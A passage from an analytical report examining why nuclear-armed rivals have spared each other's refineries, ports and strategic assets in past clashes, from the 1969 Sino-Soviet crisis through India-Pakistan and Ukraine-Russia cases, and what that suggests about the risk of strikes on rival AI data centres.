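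American pressure was probably not decisive. Declassified papers published online by the National Security Archive (2001) show American officials speculating about a Soviet attack. Gerson reports that the State Department put the odds well below 50 percent, while Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, took the possibility more seriously. The documents show that the administration had decided to stay neutral, and Gerson found nothing in the archives to support a Chinese magazine's 2010 claim that Washington had threatened to answer a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons.

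The threat was dangerous even without an attack. By October some Chinese leaders feared that the aircraft bringing the Soviet negotiators might be carrying nuclear weapons. Mao left Beijing, and on 18 October his defence minister, Lin Biao, put China's nuclear forces on alert without first getting Mao's approval. Gerson calls this the only such alert in China's history. He thinks China's reaction almost certainly went beyond what Moscow intended or expected.

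### The order not to cross the line, 1999

On 25 May 1999, three weeks after shepherds spotted Pakistani soldiers on the heights above Kargil, the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, agreed to let the air force join the fighting. According to *Air War at the Top of the World* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012), by the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, the air chief, A. Y. Tipnis, accepted that his pilots would bomb only positions on the Indian side of the line of control, but asked whether they could fly across it during their attacks, and Vajpayee refused. The Tribune reported that Tipnis later told an audience he had never heard the prime minister speak so firmly.

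India had the aircraft and the time to widen the fighting. Lambeth gives it about 750 front-line fighters to Pakistan's 350, with an even larger advantage in modern ones, and the war lasted 74 days. The order forced pilots to approach their targets from directions that were often ineffective and sometimes unsafe. Vajpayee kept it even after India lost two fighters and a helicopter in the first three days of flying, one of the fighters to engine failure.

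The dispute partly explains this. India wanted its mountain posts back, and bombing a factory in Punjab would not have recovered them. But the dispute doesn't explain the ban on crossing the line, because crossing it, as Tipnis asked to do, would have helped India retake the posts. Fear of a wider war is the natural explanation, but Lambeth gives no reason for the order, and India had another possible motive. It wanted foreign governments to treat Pakistan as the aggressor, which was easier to argue if only Pakistan had crossed the line. In July President Clinton pressed Pakistan's prime minister to withdraw his troops. Vajpayee may have valued such support as much as he feared escalation, and either motive would have led to the same order.

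The restraint was also less complete than the order suggests. According to Indian Defence Review, Tipnis claimed years later that he had authorised escort pilots to chase Pakistani aircraft back across the line. Vinod Patney, who ran the air force's western command, said he had used fighter patrols to signal that he was "angling for an enlarged conflict". Pakistan's F-16s usually stayed 10 to 20 miles behind the line and did not engage. So the air war stayed small partly because Pakistan declined to enlarge it. Pakistan may simply have lacked the means, since it had about 30 F-16s against 145 comparable Indian aircraft.

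Kargil is only limited evidence about why valuable targets were spared, because nobody at the meeting on 25 May is known to have proposed hitting one. The Indian government accepted losses to respect a threshold that both sides recognised, and it would presumably have been at least as careful about a refinery hundreds of kilometres beyond it.

### Attacks that India prepared or threatened, 2002 and 2019

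After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India mobilised nearly 800,000 troops. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) cites reports that India planned to seize ground across the line of control, and that it prepared a large commando operation there for January 2002 but called it off. The troops stood down in October 2002 without a war.

The planned targets were all in Kashmir, as the quarrel explanation would predict. Why India did not attack even these is harder to settle. Pakistan's army mobilised first, because its peacetime bases are closer to the border, so India lost any chance of surprise. The United States, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, pressed India hard to hold back once Pakistan's military ruler had cracked down on militant groups. Yusuf and Zeb think the crisis confirmed Pakistan's faith in its deterrent, but Moeed Yusuf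 was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022 and is hardly neutral. But, more surprisingly, they also describe most of Pakistan's nuclear signalling as noise, much of it addressed to the United States, which Pakistan hoped would restrain India. On this view, fear of escalation did matter, though much of it was felt by the United States.

The 2019 threat, if it was real, came closer to being carried out. On the evening of 27 February, while Pakistan was holding an Indian pilot, India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, telephoned Asim Munir, then the head of Pakistan's main intelligence agency. *India, Pakistan threatened to unleash missiles at each other* (2019), a Reuters investigation carried by Arab News, reports that Doval said India was ready to escalate. A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat separately told Reuters that India had also threatened to fire six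 missiles at targets inside Pakistan, though neither would say who delivered the threat. The minister said Pakistan had promised to fire three missiles for every Indian one. All of the missiles would have carried conventional warheads.

An Indian official told Reuters that India knew of no such threat. Lewis notes that other accounts put the number at nine or twelve missiles and leave open whether the threat was a bluff. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, later told election crowds that he had been prepared for a "night of murder" if Pakistan did not return the pilot, but saying so could help him win votes. Pakistan announced the pilot's release on 28 February, after calls from American officials and, by the Pakistani minister's account, from China and the United Arab Emirates.

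Nobody has named the targets. They may have been militant camps, in which case the episode doesn't help explain why industry was spared. If India had six missiles ready to fire, it didn't lack the means to attack. The best explanation is that the crisis ended early, since the pilot's return removed the reason for the attack within a day. Fear of retaliation may also have contributed, because a promise to reply threefold gives a government a reason to accept a way out, but no Indian account of the decision confirms this.

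### Karachi in 2025 and in 1971

The quarrel behind a clash can explain its first targets better than its later ones, as the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* interprets India's opening strikes on the headquarters of two militant groups as a signal of proportionality, since they hit terrorist bases in return for terrorist violence. Pakistan could not reply in kind because, as The Cipher Brief's *On the Brink of Another India-Pakistan War* points out, India has no known militant camps. Any reply on Indian soil had to hit something else, and within three days both countries were attacking air bases that had no part in the original dispute.

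The Indian navy did not fire at Pakistan during those four days. Vice Admiral A. N. Pramod, the navy's director general of operations, told reporters on 11 May that the fleet had been deployed in the northern Arabian Sea, ready to strike targets at sea and on land, including in Karachi. Most of Pakistan's sea trade passes through the city, which also has oil terminals and refineries. Pramod did not say what the navy would have hit there, so the target could have been a warship or a naval headquarters rather than an oil terminal.

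His statement is evidence that the navy could have attacked, though a service that did not fight in a popular war has reason to stress how ready it was. If it was ready, there are two likely explanations for why it did not attack. India's government may have held it back because an attack on Pakistan's main port could look like the start of a blockade, and Pakistani officials have named economic strangulation among the things that might lead them to use nuclear weapons. Or the fighting may have ended before the navy was ordered to attack. The range of targets had certainly been widening fast before foreign governments pressed for a ceasefire. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) lists the United States, Britain and the Gulf states as the main ones, and the Stimson Center credits Washington with a major role in the final hours.

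General Chauhan's account of the last morning suggests that the early end to the fighting doesn't fully explain why the most valuable targets were spared. When India added targets for its final attack, it chose more air bases. Chauhan was choosing from the air force's list rather than the navy's, but if India had been working up to ports and refineries, this would have been the time to hit one.

India had hit Karachi's oil before, in the 1971 war over what is now Bangladesh. Indian missile boats attacked shipping off the city on 4 December and returned four nights later. The missiles and separate air raids set fire to the oil tanks at Keamari, beside the port. Accounts differ about which fires the navy started and which the air force started, but the tanks burned for days and Pakistan lost a large part of its fuel reserve. Neither country had nuclear weapons at the time, as India did not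 test a nuclear device until 1974 and Pakistan was further behind.

The comparison is useful because both conflicts involved the same two states and the same city. India's weapons were much cruder in 1971 than in 2025, so lack of means can't explain why it attacked Karachi's oil in 1971 and spared it in 2025. The subject of the quarrel is also a poor explanation, since India attacked the oil tanks in 1971 even though that war began in East Pakistan, some 2,000 kilometres from Karachi.

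The scale of the fighting had also changed. In 1971 the two armies were fighting on two fronts, in a war that ended with Pakistan losing its eastern wing and half its population. Burning an enemy's fuel is useful when its tanks and ships will need it the following week, but much less useful in a reprisal that both sides expect to finish in days. India might therefore have spared Pakistan's oil stores in 2025 even if Pakistan had no nuclear weapons. The most likely effect of nuclear fear was indirect. It may have discouraged both states from starting another war on the scale of 1971, in which oil stores would become ordinary targets. If so, the industrial sites were spared partly because the clashes were small, and they would lose that protection in a longer one.

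### Is the restraint weakening?

In August 2025 Indian media reported that Field Marshal Asim Munir, Pakistan's army chief, had named the Jamnagar oil refinery as a target in a future war. The refinery, in the Indian state of Gujarat, belongs to Mukesh Ambani's Reliance and is generally described as the largest in the world. A deliberate attack on it would go clearly beyond anything nuclear-armed states have done to each other.

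The report is thinly sourced. Munir spoke at a private dinner in Tampa, Florida, where the hosts reportedly barred phones, and the published quotations come from some of the guests' memories. No recording or official text is known. In some versions, he did not name the refinery but referred to a social media post that paired a picture of Ambani with a Quran passage, and said it showed what Pakistan would do next time. Pakistan's foreign ministry accused India of twisting his words. He may well have said something of the kind, since several guests seem to have given similar accounts. But a second-hand account of a dinner remark, published in the country it threatened, is poor evidence of a war plan.

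Others have had the same idea independently of Munir. In ThePrint's *Pakistan's next target could be India's economy* (2025), the columnist R. Jagannathan predicts that Pakistan will attack the refineries and ports of Gujarat, which are close to the border and whose loss would shake investors' confidence in India. He calls this his "best guess" and cites no intelligence, so his column is better evidence of what Indians have begun to worry about than of what Pakistan intends.

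The threats on the public record are more general. In the autumn of 2025 India's army chief told Pakistan to stop sponsoring terrorism if it wanted to keep its place on the map, and Pakistan's military answered that it could hit the farthest parts of India. Neither threat mentioned industry. In August 2025 Pakistan had announced a new army rocket force, which gives it more ways to reach distant targets of any kind.

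Elizabeth Threlkeld, who directs the Stimson Center's South Asia programme, makes the most careful argument that the next clash will be worse. In *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (Foreign Affairs, May 2026), she writes that military planners on both sides have concluded that they must strike faster, farther and in greater volume, and that both sides are buying weapons and reorganising their forces accordingly. They also seem increasingly sure that heavier conventional fighting would not bring nuclear war, after escalating several steps in 2025 without serious consequences. Modi has declared a "new normal" in which India will not give in to nuclear blackmail. Crisis Group urges India to abandon its doctrine of answering every terrorist attack with strikes on Pakistan.

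Threlkeld thinks this confidence is partly justified, because an exchange of precise missiles may be less likely than an invasion to provoke a deliberate nuclear response. She worries instead about inadvertent use, as new weapons and new kinds of target give each side more to misread. Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be 'more dangerous', analysts warn* quotes her as expecting "deeper strikes, shorter timelines, and new domains". None of this amounts to a plan to bomb refineries, and both states could strike faster and farther while still aiming only at military sites.

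Her point about mediation may matter more. President Trump's claims to have stopped a nuclear war have annoyed the Indian government, which insists that other countries stay out of its disputes with Pakistan, and Threlkeld expects the United States to find the next crisis harder to manage. If American pressure helped to stop the fighting in 2025 before the range of targets widened further, a clash without that pressure might last longer. As of autumn 2026, there has been no new clash, so these ideas remain untested.

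### Which explanation fits which case?

Lack of means is the weakest of the four explanations. It may apply to Pakistan's air force in 1999 and perhaps to India in 2002, after it had lost the chance of surprise, but the Soviet Union in 1969 and India in 1999, 2019 and 2025 could all have hit more than they did. The explanation that the fighting ended early fits 2019 well and 2025 in part, but it does not fit Kargil in 1999. What the two sides were fighting over explains India's plans in 2002, its first strikes in 2025, and why the fighting at Kargil did not involve industry.

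The evidence for fear of escalation is strongest in 1969 and in Vajpayee's order, although Moscow may never have meant to strike and Vajpayee also had to consider foreign opinion. Fear of escalation probably also encouraged restraint in 2025, alongside pressure for a ceasefire, and the contrast with 1971 fits this explanation. The fear did not have to be of nuclear weapons. Soviet officers seem to have worried more about an endless ground war than about China's few missiles.

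The explanation that matters most for AI clusters is what the states were fighting about. Many refineries and power stations were probably spared simply because they weren't the subject of the dispute. AI clusters would lose that protection if two states were competing to build the most capable AI, because the dispute would be about the clusters themselves. The nearest precedent is 1969, when the Soviet Union, worried by China's nuclear programme, threatened it and then settled for talks.

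## What happened when states without nuclear weapons struck a nuclear power's vital assets?

States without nuclear weapons have attacked nuclear powers' refineries, which nuclear-armed rivals have so far spared in clashes with each other. Since 2024 Ukraine has hit Russian early-warning radars, strategic bombers and about half of Russia's large refineries. Iran has damaged Israel's largest refinery and, by its own account, fired missiles at the nuclear research centre near Dimona. Neither Russia nor Israel replied with a nuclear weapon. These cases show that a strike on a strategic homeland asset does not always bring nuclear war. Whether they also show that a nuclear-armed state could safely do the same depends on how much the attackers' lack of nuclear weapons mattered.

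### Russia's early-warning radars, 2024

In late May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar sites. These radars detect ballistic missiles in flight, and a government that loses them may not learn of a nuclear attack until the warheads land. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir, in southern Russia. At Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, the images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* describes the Armavir attack as apparently the first of its kind on Russia's strategic defences.

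Ukrainian officials said the radars were monitoring Ukrainian forces, drones and missiles. James Acton, an expert on nuclear policy, calculated that they could hardly do so, because the curve of the earth hides most of Ukraine from the Armavir radar and the Orsk radar faces Kazakhstan. The US government also believed the sites had played no part in the war. It complained to Kyiv because it worried that Moscow might see the attacks as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that the Americans had known of the attacks or even directed them.

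Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, warned of an "asymmetrical response". No later Russian action is known to have been that response, although Russia's nuclear doctrine already allowed nuclear use in response to attacks that would undermine its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The damage did little to weaken that ability, because both radars face south, while American land-based missiles would come over the Arctic, a route that other Russian radars watch.

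### Strategic bombers, 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian bomber bases with drones launched from inside Russia. The bombers can carry nuclear cruise missiles, and with land-based missiles and submarines they make up Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine attacked them because they also fire conventional cruise missiles at its cities.

Ukraine's security service claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. Independent counts are much lower. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports 15 aircraft confirmed destroyed by satellite images and up to 23 visible in drone footage. American officials estimated that Ukraine had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed around 10 of them, according to aviationnews.eu's *U.S. Estimates Ukraine Destroyed 10 Russian Warplanes in Weekend Drone Strikes*. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* puts the number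 of strategic bombers destroyed at 11, based on foreign officials' statements that image analysts corroborated. Some of the difference comes from which aircraft and what damage each source counts. At one base, for example, Janes (2025) identified four destroyed bombers and a destroyed transport aircraft.

Ten or eleven bombers would be roughly a tenth of Russia's long-range fleet, and Russia no longer builds the types it lost. Ryabkov said that the aircraft were only damaged and Russia would repair them. President Trump said Vladimir Putin had told him by telephone that Russia would have to respond. On 6 June Russia launched more than 400 drones and over 40 missiles at Kyiv and other cities, and its defence ministry called this a reply to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". But Russia had sent more drones at Ukraine the night before the attack on the bombers, so it is hard to say how much of the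 later raid was retaliation.

This is the most serious damage that any state is known to have done to a nuclear power's nuclear forces. Russia still had its submarines, its land-based missiles and most of its bombers, so its leaders had no reason to fear that they were about to lose the ability to retaliate.

### Refineries, ports and arms plants

Ukraine began attacking Russian refineries in earnest in early 2024, but for nearly two years the damage to Russia's total output was small. Reuters calculated in *Russia using spare capacity to counter drone strikes* (Business Day, 2025) that attacks and planned maintenance together took 20 per cent of refining capacity offline at the worst point, between August and October 2025. Yet refining fell by 6 per cent, and by 3 per cent over the first ten months of the year. Ukraine had hit at least 17 major refineries by then, but Russian refineries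 had been running well below full capacity, so companies could restart idle units, and they repaired most of the damaged units within weeks.

The losses were much larger in the autumn of 2026. On 11 October President Trump announced a ceasefire on energy targets, which neither side acknowledged agreeing to. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian strikes cut Russia's oil refining capacity by 30%, Reuters reports* quotes President Zelensky as saying Ukraine would stop only if Russia stopped attacking Ukrainian energy sites. Ukraine's attacks eased for about two weeks, then resumed on a larger scale. By mid-November they had disrupted or halted work at 15 of Russia's 35 major refineries, according to industry sources in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Halve Russian Oil Refining in November*. Those 15 have about 54 per cent of the country's refining capacity, though many kept working at a lower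 rate.

Russia no longer publishes refining data, so all estimates of the loss are indirect. They come from the industry sources, the analytics firm Kpler and Ukraine's defence ministry. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels* reports Kpler's figures, and UA.News' *Ukraine has reduced oil refining in Russia by 30%* (2026) summarises the ministry's report.

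| Who made the estimate | What it measures | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's defence ministry (UA.News) | Share of refining capacity offline, when nine refineries were affected | 20–35% |
| Industry sources (Reuters) | Crude oil processed per day, mid-November against late October | 45% |
| Industry sources (Reuters) | Average for November so far, against September and October | 5–10% |
| Kpler (RBC-Ukraine) | Average for November against October | 24% |

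The figures conflict less than they seem to. The 45 per cent figure compares a very bad week with a good one. The industry sources gave their much smaller figure for the monthly average in mid-November, when that average still included the better days at the start of the month. This probably explains most of the gap between their figure and Kpler's. The best single comparison is with a normal year. *Ukraine launches record number of strikes on Russian refineries in November* (Dzheripa, 2025) cites Kpler's estimate that Russia usually processes 5.3 to 5.5 million barrels a day in late autumn. In November 2026 it processed about 3.2 million, roughly 40 per cent less. Kpler's analyst said Russian refining had last been so low in 1998–99.

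After drone attacks, Russia produced 2.5 million tonnes of petrol in November, down from 3.5 million a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Russische Benzinproduktion wegen Drohnenangriffen um ein Viertel eingebrochen*. Output was about 20 per cent below domestic demand. Some regions rationed fuel, and one oil company limited drivers to 60 litres at a time. Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak admitted a shortage but said that consumers were not yet feeling it. Russia was also importing diesel, although it had been the world's second-largest exporter of it before 2022.

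The attacks on ports also hurt other countries. Dzheripa reports four attacks on Black Sea oil terminals in November 2025. One damaged a mooring point at the Caspian Pipeline Consortium's terminal near Novorossiysk. The consortium mostly exports Kazakh oil and has American shareholders. Halyna Royuk (2025), writing for a Ukrainian news site, cites analysts who thought the attack had cut the terminal's exports by about half. A year later Reuters described Ukraine's strikes on Russian ports as "crippling".

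Less is known about the damage to arms plants, because no market analyst tracks how many missiles a factory ships. In July 2025 drones hit a plant that makes air-defence systems in Izhevsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The regional governor confirmed three deaths. In November 2026 Ukraine's General Staff said it had destroyed a plant near St Petersburg involved in supplying fuel for Iskander ballistic missiles, according to a headline in UNN's *Recent Ukrainian attacks have reduced Russia's oil refining capacity by 30%* (2026). Given how much Ukraine overstated its success against the bombers, its claim alone is weak evidence that the plant was destroyed.

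### What Russia did in reply

Russia responded with more conventional bombing. It had been attacking Ukraine's power grid since October 2022, well before Ukraine's main campaign against refineries, so by 2024 it was already using the most obvious punishment. On 19 November 2024 Putin signed a revised nuclear doctrine, announced in September, that loosened the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Two days later, after Ukraine had fired American and British missiles at targets inside Russia, Russia launched a new nuclear-capable missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The launch was a nuclear signal, but a carefully limited one, since the missile carried no nuclear warhead and Russia notified the United States shortly beforehand.

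Russia retaliated more directly in November 2026. On 17 November a Ukrainian missile brought down part of the roadway on the bridge that links Russia to occupied Crimea. Putin promised a reply "much more painful" than the damage to the bridge. Three nights later Russian missiles hit three bridges over the Dnieper in Kyiv and the city's power supply, leaving a central district without heat, power or water. Mondo's *Svi projektili idu u jednom smjeru!* (2026) reported at least three dead. Monitoring channels cited in Fenbert's *Russia launches mass missile attack against Ukraine after Putin vows revenge* (2026) reported that Russia also sent up Tu-160 bombers, which can carry nuclear or conventional missiles.

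On 24 November Putin told oil executives that retaliation for the refinery attacks was "inevitable", as *Putin says Ukraine hits Russian oil plants despite Trump's requests, promises retaliation* (2026) reports. He also said that the attacks could not do Russia critical damage, according to Fakti.bg's *Vladimir Putin* (2026). A leader in his position would say this whether or not it was true, but the claim also gave him a public reason not to escalate further.

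TASS's *NATO, Ukraine creating threats to nuclear security, NPT* summarises an article published the day before by Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. Medvedev argued that Ukraine and its Western backers had, formally, already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, but that events had not yet made one immediately necessary. He added that the president weighs the harm done to Russia against the response. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, sees the article as another attempt to frighten Western governments into restraining Ukraine. That is probably right, and it makes Medvedev's concession more telling, because even an official whose job is to make the threat sound serious accepts that Russia can consider its conditions for nuclear use met and still decide against it.

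### Iraqi and Iranian missiles on Israel

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, but foreign governments and analysts have assumed for decades that it does. Between 18 January and 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired about 40 ballistic missiles at Israel, most of them at Tel Aviv and Haifa. The missiles damaged thousands of homes but killed only two people directly. In February Iraq announced that it had fired at the Dimona reactor, but those missiles fell in the Negev desert and did not damage the reactor.

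Israel did not retaliate. The United States was leading a coalition against Iraq that included several Arab states, and it feared that an Israeli attack would break up the coalition. It sent Israel Patriot air-defence missiles and used its own aircraft to hunt for the Iraqi launchers. Iraq had chemical weapons but did not put them on the missiles it fired at Israel, perhaps because Saddam Hussein feared how Israel or the United States would respond.

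Iran's attacks have been much larger. In April 2024, two weeks after Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners intercepted nearly all of them, and Israel replied with a small strike on an air-defence site near Isfahan. In October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles. About thirty hit Nevatim air base, where Israel keeps some of its most advanced fighters. Israel then bombed Iranian air defences and missile factories but, after American urging, spared oil and nuclear sites.

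Iran hit Israeli industry after this exchange had become open war. In June 2025, during a twelve-day war that Israel began, Iranian missiles damaged the Bazan refinery in Haifa and killed three employees. A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 18 March, Israel struck gas facilities linked to Iran's South Pars field. An Iranian attack damaged Bazan again the next day, and Iranian state television presented the attack as retaliation. Ynet's *Damage at Haifa oil refineries after Iranian missile attack* reports a missile with a cluster warhead, while JNS's *Iranian missile shrapnel damages Haifa refinery* attributes the damage to debris from a missile Israel had intercepted. Another missile damaged the refinery on 30 March.

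Israeli officials played the damage down. JNS's *Iran missile hits Haifa refinery, causes 'no fuel disruption'* (2026) reports that after the last of these attacks, the energy minister said the missile had missed the production facilities and would not affect fuel supply. But The Yeshiva World's *BAZAN DAMAGE* reports that a draft order from the interior ministry indicated Bazan would not complete its repairs before 2028. Both statements may be accurate, since a refinery can keep supplying fuel while parts of it await rebuilding. Governments at war also have reasons to play down damage, which may include wanting to avoid escalation.

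Iran also fired at the area around Israel's nuclear research centre. On 21 March 2026 at least two Iranian missiles got through Israeli defences and hit the towns of Dimona and Arad. They injured more than 100 people, according to Ya Libnan's *Over 100 injured, 11 seriously, in Iranian missile strikes* (2026). Iranian state media said the attack targeted the research centre, about ten kilometres from Dimona, in response to an American strike on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz earlier that day. The International Atomic Energy Agency had no indication of damage to the centre. Israel's prime minister and military chief promised to continue the war, and Israel did so with conventional weapons. The two countries were still exchanging strikes in June, when Israel hit a petrochemical plant in south-western Iran, according to Ynet's *Iran launches missile barrage at central, southern Israel* (2026).

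Because the missiles missed, nobody knows how Israel would have reacted to a wrecked reactor. Israel did not respond to the attempt with nuclear weapons, but it already had strong reasons not to. By 30 March, after a month of war, Iran's missiles had killed 25 people in Israeli-controlled territory. Those deaths were terrible but did not threaten the state's survival, and Israel could bomb Iran almost at will.

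### How far do these cases apply to a nuclear-armed attacker?

None of these attacks belongs in the tolerated range, because the attackers had no nuclear weapons and most of the attacks took place during a large war. Four differences matter for a state considering a strike on a rival's AI clusters.

Ukraine could not follow its attack on the Armavir radar with a nuclear strike. If American missiles had hit the same radar, Russian commanders would have had to consider whether they were about to lose their nuclear forces, and whether to launch while they still could. An attack by a nuclear-armed state is therefore far more dangerous than one by a non-nuclear state when the target serves the victim's nuclear forces or looks as if it might. The difference is smaller for a refinery, because losing one does not stop anyone from launching a missile.

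An attacker's nuclear weapons can also restrain the victim. Ukraine could not have answered a Russian nuclear strike with one of its own, although Russia did have to consider the United States, which had warned it in 2022 of "catastrophic consequences". If Russia held back even so, a victim that would certainly face nuclear retaliation should be still more reluctant to use nuclear weapons deliberately. This is the best argument for applying the evidence from Ukraine to clashes between two nuclear powers, and it is a good one for deliberate nuclear use. It is less reassuring about a strike that the victim misreads, or a conventional war that escalates out of control.

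Russia had also been at war with Ukraine for more than two years when the drones reached Armavir, so it did not have to decide whether the attack meant war. If a missile hit an American or Chinese data centre in peacetime, the government would have to make that decision within hours. Such a strike by a nuclear-armed rival would therefore be more dangerous than Ukraine's, because it could start a war.

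Iraq's missiles are the main evidence against this, since Israel was not a party to the Gulf War when they landed. Iran's attack of April 2024 is another partial exception, because it came before open war between the two countries. But in 1991 the United States was already bombing Iraq, so Israel could leave it to its ally to punish Iraq. In 2024 Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of Iran's missiles and drones, which made a small response much easier to justify at home. The owner of a destroyed AI cluster would probably have neither an ally already bombing the attacker nor a successful defence to point to.

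The losses also came gradually. Russia's refining fell by 3 per cent in 2025 and was about 40 per cent below normal in late 2026, but no single attack accounts for more than a small part of that. Each time, the Kremlin had to decide whether another refinery fire justified a response that the previous one had not. The attack on the bombers was much more sudden, though it destroyed only about a tenth of them. A state that wanted to stop a rival from completing a decisive AI system could not spend two years wearing down its data centres. It would have to do most of the damage at once, before the rival could move the work elsewhere, and that is more dangerous than what Ukraine did. A long campaign of minor sabotage would be closer to the Ukrainian case, but it would give the rival time to repair and disperse, as Russia's refiners did in 2025.

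Finally, Russia and Israel could retaliate with conventional weapons. Russia could black out Kyiv, and Israel could bomb gas fields and missile factories. A government that can retaliate this way has little need to use nuclear weapons, so a strike by a nuclear-armed rival would be less dangerous if the victim could also respond conventionally. The United States and China both have powerful conventional forces, but China has far fewer conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland than the United States has that can reach China. After losing an AI cluster, Beijing might have to choose between doing little, attacking American bases in Asia, and using forces that Washington could mistake for nuclear ones.

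Conventional retaliation would also be riskier against a nuclear power. Russia can bomb Ukrainian power stations without fearing a nuclear reply. If China struck American power stations in retaliation for a strike on a data centre, it would have to consider how the United States might respond, and the United States would have to consider China's next move before and after responding. Conventional options make an immediate nuclear response less likely, but each conventional strike between nuclear powers could lead to further escalation.

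### The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites

In the strikes on Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja's nearest precedent for MAIM, the roles were reversed, with nuclear-armed states attacking a state without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and American bombers joined in on 22 June. The U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (2025) claimed that the bombers had destroyed the main underground enrichment plant and set the programme back by years. Independent experts thought the programme as a whole was far from destroyed, and Jeffrey Lewis told Brumfiel and Hurt (2025), in *Satellites show damage to Iran’s nuclear program*, that some really important parts had not been hit. Iran responded to the American attack by firing missiles at a U.S. air base in Qatar, after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within a day. The strikes closely resemble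 MAIM in one respect, because they were meant to stop a rival's programme before it matured. They also suggest that one round of bombing may not be enough, since within nine months both attackers were at war with Iran again and Iran was reporting a new strike on Natanz. But the United States and Israel could attack again because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the victim had nuclear weapons, each further strike could put the attacker's own cities at risk, so Iran's limited response in 2025 is weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond to the loss of an AI cluster.

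## Which targets do nuclear powers say would change the nature of a war?

Most nuclear-armed states have given some account of what might lead them to use nuclear weapons. These accounts could cover a non-nuclear attack because of its target, such as nuclear command posts or civilian infrastructure, or because of its effect, such as a threat to the survival of the state, whatever the attacker hit. An attack on an AI cluster could qualify on either ground, though the officials who drafted the accounts were probably thinking of other things.

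### The United States: "civilian population or infrastructure"

The US Department of Defense has set out American policy on nuclear use in Nuclear Posture Reviews under each president from Bill Clinton to Joe Biden. The most explicit, the *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), limits nuclear use to "extreme circumstances". These could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies or its partners, or attacks on nuclear forces, their command or their warning systems.

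The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, calls these sentences unprecedented because the 2010 review mentioned "extreme circumstances" without such a list. An official presenting the new review told reporters that it "clarifies long-standing policy", according to a transcript from what is now the US Department of War. The official was partly right, since in 2010 the Obama administration also kept open a "narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might deter a conventional attack. But it did not tell rivals that these might include attacks on infrastructure.

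Refineries, power grids and data centres are all infrastructure in the ordinary sense, so whether an attack on one would count depends on the words "significant" and "strategic", which the 2018 passage illustrates but doesn't define. An attack that blacked out half the country probably would count, while the loss of one refinery could hardly do so. A data centre that mainly stored company records would be closer to the refinery. An AI cluster that the government was relying on to keep its military lead would be a stronger candidate, but because the passage uses the word "could", the president wouldn't be committed to anything even then.

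The 2018 list also covers attacks by any non-nuclear means. Air & Space Forces Magazine took it to include a debilitating cyberattack, or one that badly damaged the power grid. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already recommended keeping nuclear weapons as the last resort against a cyberattack that threatened the country's existence. Cyber sabotage of a single AI project would fall far short of that, though sabotage of the grid that supplies it would come closer because hospitals and water systems would also lose power.

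The Biden administration's 2022 review is vaguer and does not repeat the 2018 examples. It describes deterring nuclear attack as the fundamental role of nuclear weapons, but adds that they also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The administration considered and rejected a no-first-use pledge, partly because rivals were building non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage.

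It is unclear which wording applies now. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no formal new review and thought the 2018 declaratory policy, from Trump's first term, was "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review" (the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). In August Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed that declaratory policy would stay unchanged (Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026). If they meant unchanged since 2022, the policy doesn't mention infrastructure, but Colby's praise for the 2018 version suggests he would be happy to restore it. The Pentagon was reportedly still revising its nuclear guidance in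 November, when two senators wrote to oppose the changes (Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*).

The review may matter more for the weapons it recommends. Colby wants smaller nuclear options because a president might refuse to order a strategic strike whose consequences were "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about". Threatening nuclear war over a power station or a data centre has the same problem. Smaller weapons might make such a threat easier to believe, although Liang notes that the two officials gave little indication of whether they wanted the weapons to start a nuclear exchange or to respond to one.

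### Russia: a "critical threat"

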